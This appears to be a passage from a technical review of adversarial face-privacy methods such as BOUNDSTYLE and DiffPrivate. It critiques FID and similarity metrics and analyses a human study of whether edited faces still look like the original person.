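On LFW, T was 0.43 for the diffusion method DiffPrivate and 0.76 for BOUNDSTYLE. If BOUNDSTYLE's genuine errors transferred no better than DiffPrivate's (t = 0.43), it would still reach 0.76 with 59% of its successes having changed the person. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured that share (q). A high transfer score can come from a weakness that recognisers share or from a real change of identity, and the score alone doesn't show which.

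### What FID measures in a set of faces

Suppose someone tries to protect 1,000 portraits by shuffling them so that every name goes with another person's picture. The FID between the shuffled portraits and the originals is still exactly 0, because the set of pictures hasn't changed.

FID is also an unreliable measure of whether faces look natural. Its features come from Inception, a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, whose categories include seat belts and bow ties but not faces. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of generated portraits affect FID most and found that, on average, these were outside the face.

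They then generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and drew 50,000 of them to bring the set's Inception features closer to those of real photographs. FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, but the faces did not look clearly better. The same kind of distance calculated with CLIP features fell by only 4%.

In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023) tested FID one facial feature at a time. They made pairs of synthetic faces that differed in roughly one attribute and used them to build sets with different proportions of, say, hats or wrinkles. FID changed most with hats and very little with skin texture, chubbiness or frowning. They also blurred single regions of real photographs and found that heavy blurring of the eyes hardly affected FID, so a search could damage the eyes with little effect on the score.

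Another reason to be careful with F's lead in FID over W and W+ is that F copies photographs more closely, including backgrounds, hats and clothes, and FID is sensitive to all of these. Someone posting a holiday picture will care about the background, but copying it more closely isn't evidence that the face looks more natural.

Computing FID with a face recogniser's features instead of Inception's can reverse a ranking. In Kabra and Balakrishnan's tests, StyleGAN2 beat a latent diffusion model with Inception features (3.1 against 10.0) but lost with a face recogniser's features (17.8 against 6.9). The two scales are not comparable. The recogniser version also compares whole sets of images, so the shuffled portraits would still score 0.

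*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion models on portraits compared with human judgement. A small difference in FID between StyleGAN and diffusion methods is therefore weak evidence of which pictures look more natural.

Kabra and Balakrishnan say an accurate FID also needs at least 50,000 pictures, and that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N pictures. Li and colleagues' CelebA-HQ test set has 1,000. FID uses the covariance of the 2,048 features that Inception computes for each picture, and 1,000 pictures can't fully determine it because they can vary along at most 999 independent directions.

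The error is probably smaller when the reference set contains the originals of the altered pictures, since a set compared with itself has an FID of 0 at any size. But the more a method changes the pictures, the less of the error cancels, which could exaggerate the differences between methods. FIDs from sets of different sizes are not safe to compare.

### Closeness to the original

LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM compare each picture with its own original, so they would detect the shuffled portraits, but they penalise harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 of 255 steps gives a PSNR of 22.1 decibels and leaves the person recognisable. Changing only 1% of the pixels by 30 steps gives a much better 38.6 decibels, even if those pixels define the eyes. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than PSNR does, but it still compares pictures rather than people,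 so a second photograph of Anna, taken on another day from another angle, would score badly.

In StyleAdv, Le and Carlsson measured the quality of their style edits with LPIPS, a multi-scale version of SSIM, and mean squared error. Edits guided by an attribute such as a beard had statistically similar scores to unguided edits, so the paper gives one set of figures for both. Yet guided edits kept more of the person's likeness in the paper's example pictures. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that edits with similar closeness scores can differ in whether they preserve identity.

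### Why a recogniser cannot be the judge

Many papers on face editing measure identity by the similarity of a recogniser's embeddings. That works reasonably well for ordinary edits. An adversarial search, however, sets out to make this very score wrong. A recogniser that played no part in the search is a better judge, but it has a blind spot:

| What the search did | Surrogate | Unseen recogniser | Human viewers |
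|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited a weakness of the surrogate alone | No match | Match | Same person |
| Exploited a weakness that recognisers share | No match | No match | Same person |
| Turned the face into someone else | No match | No match | Different person |

If the unseen recogniser still matches the picture to Anna, the picture probably still shows her, but the attack hasn't transferred to that recogniser. If it finds no match, only human viewers can tell whether the attack transferred or the picture no longer shows Anna.

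Human judgement also matters more for edited faces than for real photographs. A photograph of Anna taken twenty years later shows Anna even if nobody recognises her, because she was the person photographed. No such fact determines whom an edited face shows, so if viewers consistently say that it shows somebody else, there is little basis for insisting that a recogniser should label it as Anna.

### What happened when people judged the pictures

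Shapira and colleagues showed 181 people 30 pairs of pictures each and asked whether the two pictures in each pair showed the same person or different people. Twenty pairs contained a clean photograph and another picture of the same person, which was either clean or edited by BOUNDSTYLE or DiffPrivate. The other ten pairs showed different people.

The table compares their accuracy on BOUNDSTYLE's edits with the average accuracy of seven recognisers, each tested against a search with full access to it. The figures in brackets show accuracy as a share of the accuracy on clean pairs.

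| Limit on the search | People, both datasets | Recognisers, LFW | Recognisers, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | about 85% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| β = 1 | 64.8% (76%) | 93.1% (94%) | 81.3% (82%) |
| β = 1.5 | 57.3% (67%) | 86.0% (87%) | 72.6% (73%) |
| β = 2 | 48.2% (57%) | 74.1% (75%) | 59.7% (60%) |
| β = 3 | 33.2% (39%) | 45.8% (46%) | 37.1% (37%) |

At β = 1, people had lost about a quarter of their clean accuracy, while the recognisers had lost 6% of theirs on LFW and 18% on VGG-Face. By β = 3, people and the recognisers had lost similar shares of their clean accuracy. The 95% interval for people there is 27.5% to 39.3%, or about 32% to 46% of their clean accuracy. This range includes the VGG-Face result and just reaches the LFW one.

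This is surprising because the search attacked the recognisers and used no information about human perception. If it had mainly found quirks of the recognisers, people's accuracy should not have fallen too.

At DiffPrivate's loosest limit, people still matched 47.0% of the edited pictures to the right person, almost the same as for BOUNDSTYLE at β = 2. But DiffPrivate caused far more recognition failures. The recognisers under attack averaged 35% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face, compared with 74% and 60% for BOUNDSTYLE. This difference fits the evidence that DiffPrivate also relies on faint patterns that people don't notice, though its imperfect copies of the VGG-Face photographs may account for some of the failures.

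### Reasons the study may overstate or understate the loss

The participants were chosen because they were easy to recruit, so they may not represent viewers in general. They were also mostly judging strangers, or public figures they may not have known well. Matching two photographs of a stranger is hard, as the 85% on clean pairs suggests. Anna's friends would probably still recognise her in many pictures that strangers rejected, so the study probably overstates the loss for photographs meant for friends. Strangers are the right judges, however, for an identity check by an official who has never met her.

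People who notice that several faces look odd may also become more cautious and answer "different" whenever in doubt, whereas a recogniser's threshold stays fixed. Some of the fall could reflect this caution rather than an inability to see the likeness.

On the other hand, dividing by clean accuracy may overstate how well people did. If they wrongly accepted 15% of the different-person pairs, some of their "same" answers at β = 3 would be right only by chance. After subtracting 15 percentage points from both accuracies, they would have kept only 26% of their ability to distinguish the pairs, rather than 39%.

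The study did not test photographs that were inverted but not otherwise edited, so some of the loss could come from inversion rather than the search. That part is probably small, because a straight line fitted to the four BOUNDSTYLE results reaches about 81% at β = 0, four points below the clean photographs, although the true curve may not be straight.

The human results also combine LFW and VGG-Face, two datasets on which the recognisers performed quite differently. Shapira and colleagues don't say which recogniser the search attacked to make the pictures shown, so the comparison has to use averages over all seven recognisers.

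### How many of the failures are genuine errors?

In dodging, a genuine error is a picture that a viewer accepts as Anna and the recogniser rejects. The published averages don't show how often both happen for the same picture, but they do set limits. If people accept a share p of the edited pictures and the recogniser rejects a share r, the share of genuine errors lies between

max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r)

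Of 100 pictures edited at β = 2, people accept about 48, and the recognisers reject about 32 on average when the two datasets are pooled in proportion to their size. A rejection is a genuine error only if people accept the picture, so the number of genuine errors could be anywhere from none, if people also reject all 32, to 32, if people accept them all.

| Search | People accept | Attacked recognisers reject | Genuine errors |
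|---|---|---|---|
| BOUNDSTYLE, β = 1 | 65% | 12% | 0% to 12% |
| BOUNDSTYLE, β = 2 | 48% | 32% | 0% to 32% |
| BOUNDSTYLE, β = 3 | 33% | 58% | 0% to 33% |
| DiffPrivate, limit 4 | 55% | 44% | 0% to 44% |
| DiffPrivate, limit 6 | 47% | 73% | 20% to 47% |

Only DiffPrivate at its loosest limit must have caused genuine errors, on at least about a fifth of the pictures. This assumes that the pictures in the study resembled those in the recogniser tests, and the human figure could be off by about six points either way. This minimum also applies only to recognisers attacked directly. On unseen recognisers, DiffPrivate's estimated success drops to about 40%, and the minimum falls to zero.

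The limits depend heavily on who judges the pictures. If Anna's friends accepted 90% of the pictures at β = 2, at least 22% would be genuine errors for BOUNDSTYLE too. A study that recorded the human and machine decisions for each picture could count the genuine errors directly instead of giving these wide ranges.

Some evidence suggests that BOUNDSTYLE's pictures keep more of the person's identity than strangers could see. On LFW, the recogniser that Shapira and colleagues hardened with STYLEAT matched more of these pictures correctly than the original recogniser did, even when a new search targeted it, so the pictures must have contained something that linked them to the right person. However, the threshold came from clean photographs, so it is unclear whether the hardened recogniser would also accept more edited pictures of the wrong person.

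### Have people tested the safeguards?

BOUNDSTYLE limits how far the latent code can move, and the 181 participants tested this safeguard. Tighter limits preserved more of the identity. But even at β = 1, strangers rejected about a third of the pictures, while the recognisers under attack failed on only 7% of LFW pairs and 19% of VGG-Face pairs. A limit tight enough for most people to still recognise the person would probably leave few successful attacks. Shapira and colleagues used the study to justify going no further than β = 3, and they describe their highest limits as stress tests rather than realistic settings.

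GIFT relies on its segmentation penalty, which preserves the layout of the face but not necessarily the person's identity. Li and colleagues considered penalising pixel differences instead, but expected this to cause artefacts and weaken the attack. In their main text, they support the penalty with example pictures rather than a test with viewers.

Le and Carlsson also support their attribute guidance with examples. They say they aim to defeat automated recognition, not recognition by people, and that people may still recognise the subject of an edited picture "in some cases". That is a modest claim for a tool meant to produce photographs people would want to share, and they report no human study showing how often it holds.

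None of this directly tests naturalness either. Shapira and colleagues' participants judged only whether two pictures showed the same person, not whether the edited one looked like a real photograph. They could give the same answer, "different people", whether the edited face looked like a realistic photo of someone else or just looked distorted.

Other privacy research has better study designs to build on. *Face-Off* (2020), which hides identity with adversarial noise rather than a StyleGAN search, reports user studies with 167, 163 and 93 participants. The smallest used pictures that the participants had uploaded. A similar study could test StyleGAN edits on viewers who know the faces well.

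*PrivacyGAN* (2023), which protects photographs with generative networks, includes a test to distinguish protection from anonymisation. Viewers should still recognise the person in a protected photograph but not in an anonymised one, so raters compare the original with altered pictures of the same person and with pictures of random other people. If viewers could not recognise the person in the output of a StyleGAN search, the search would be evading face recognisers by replacing the person.
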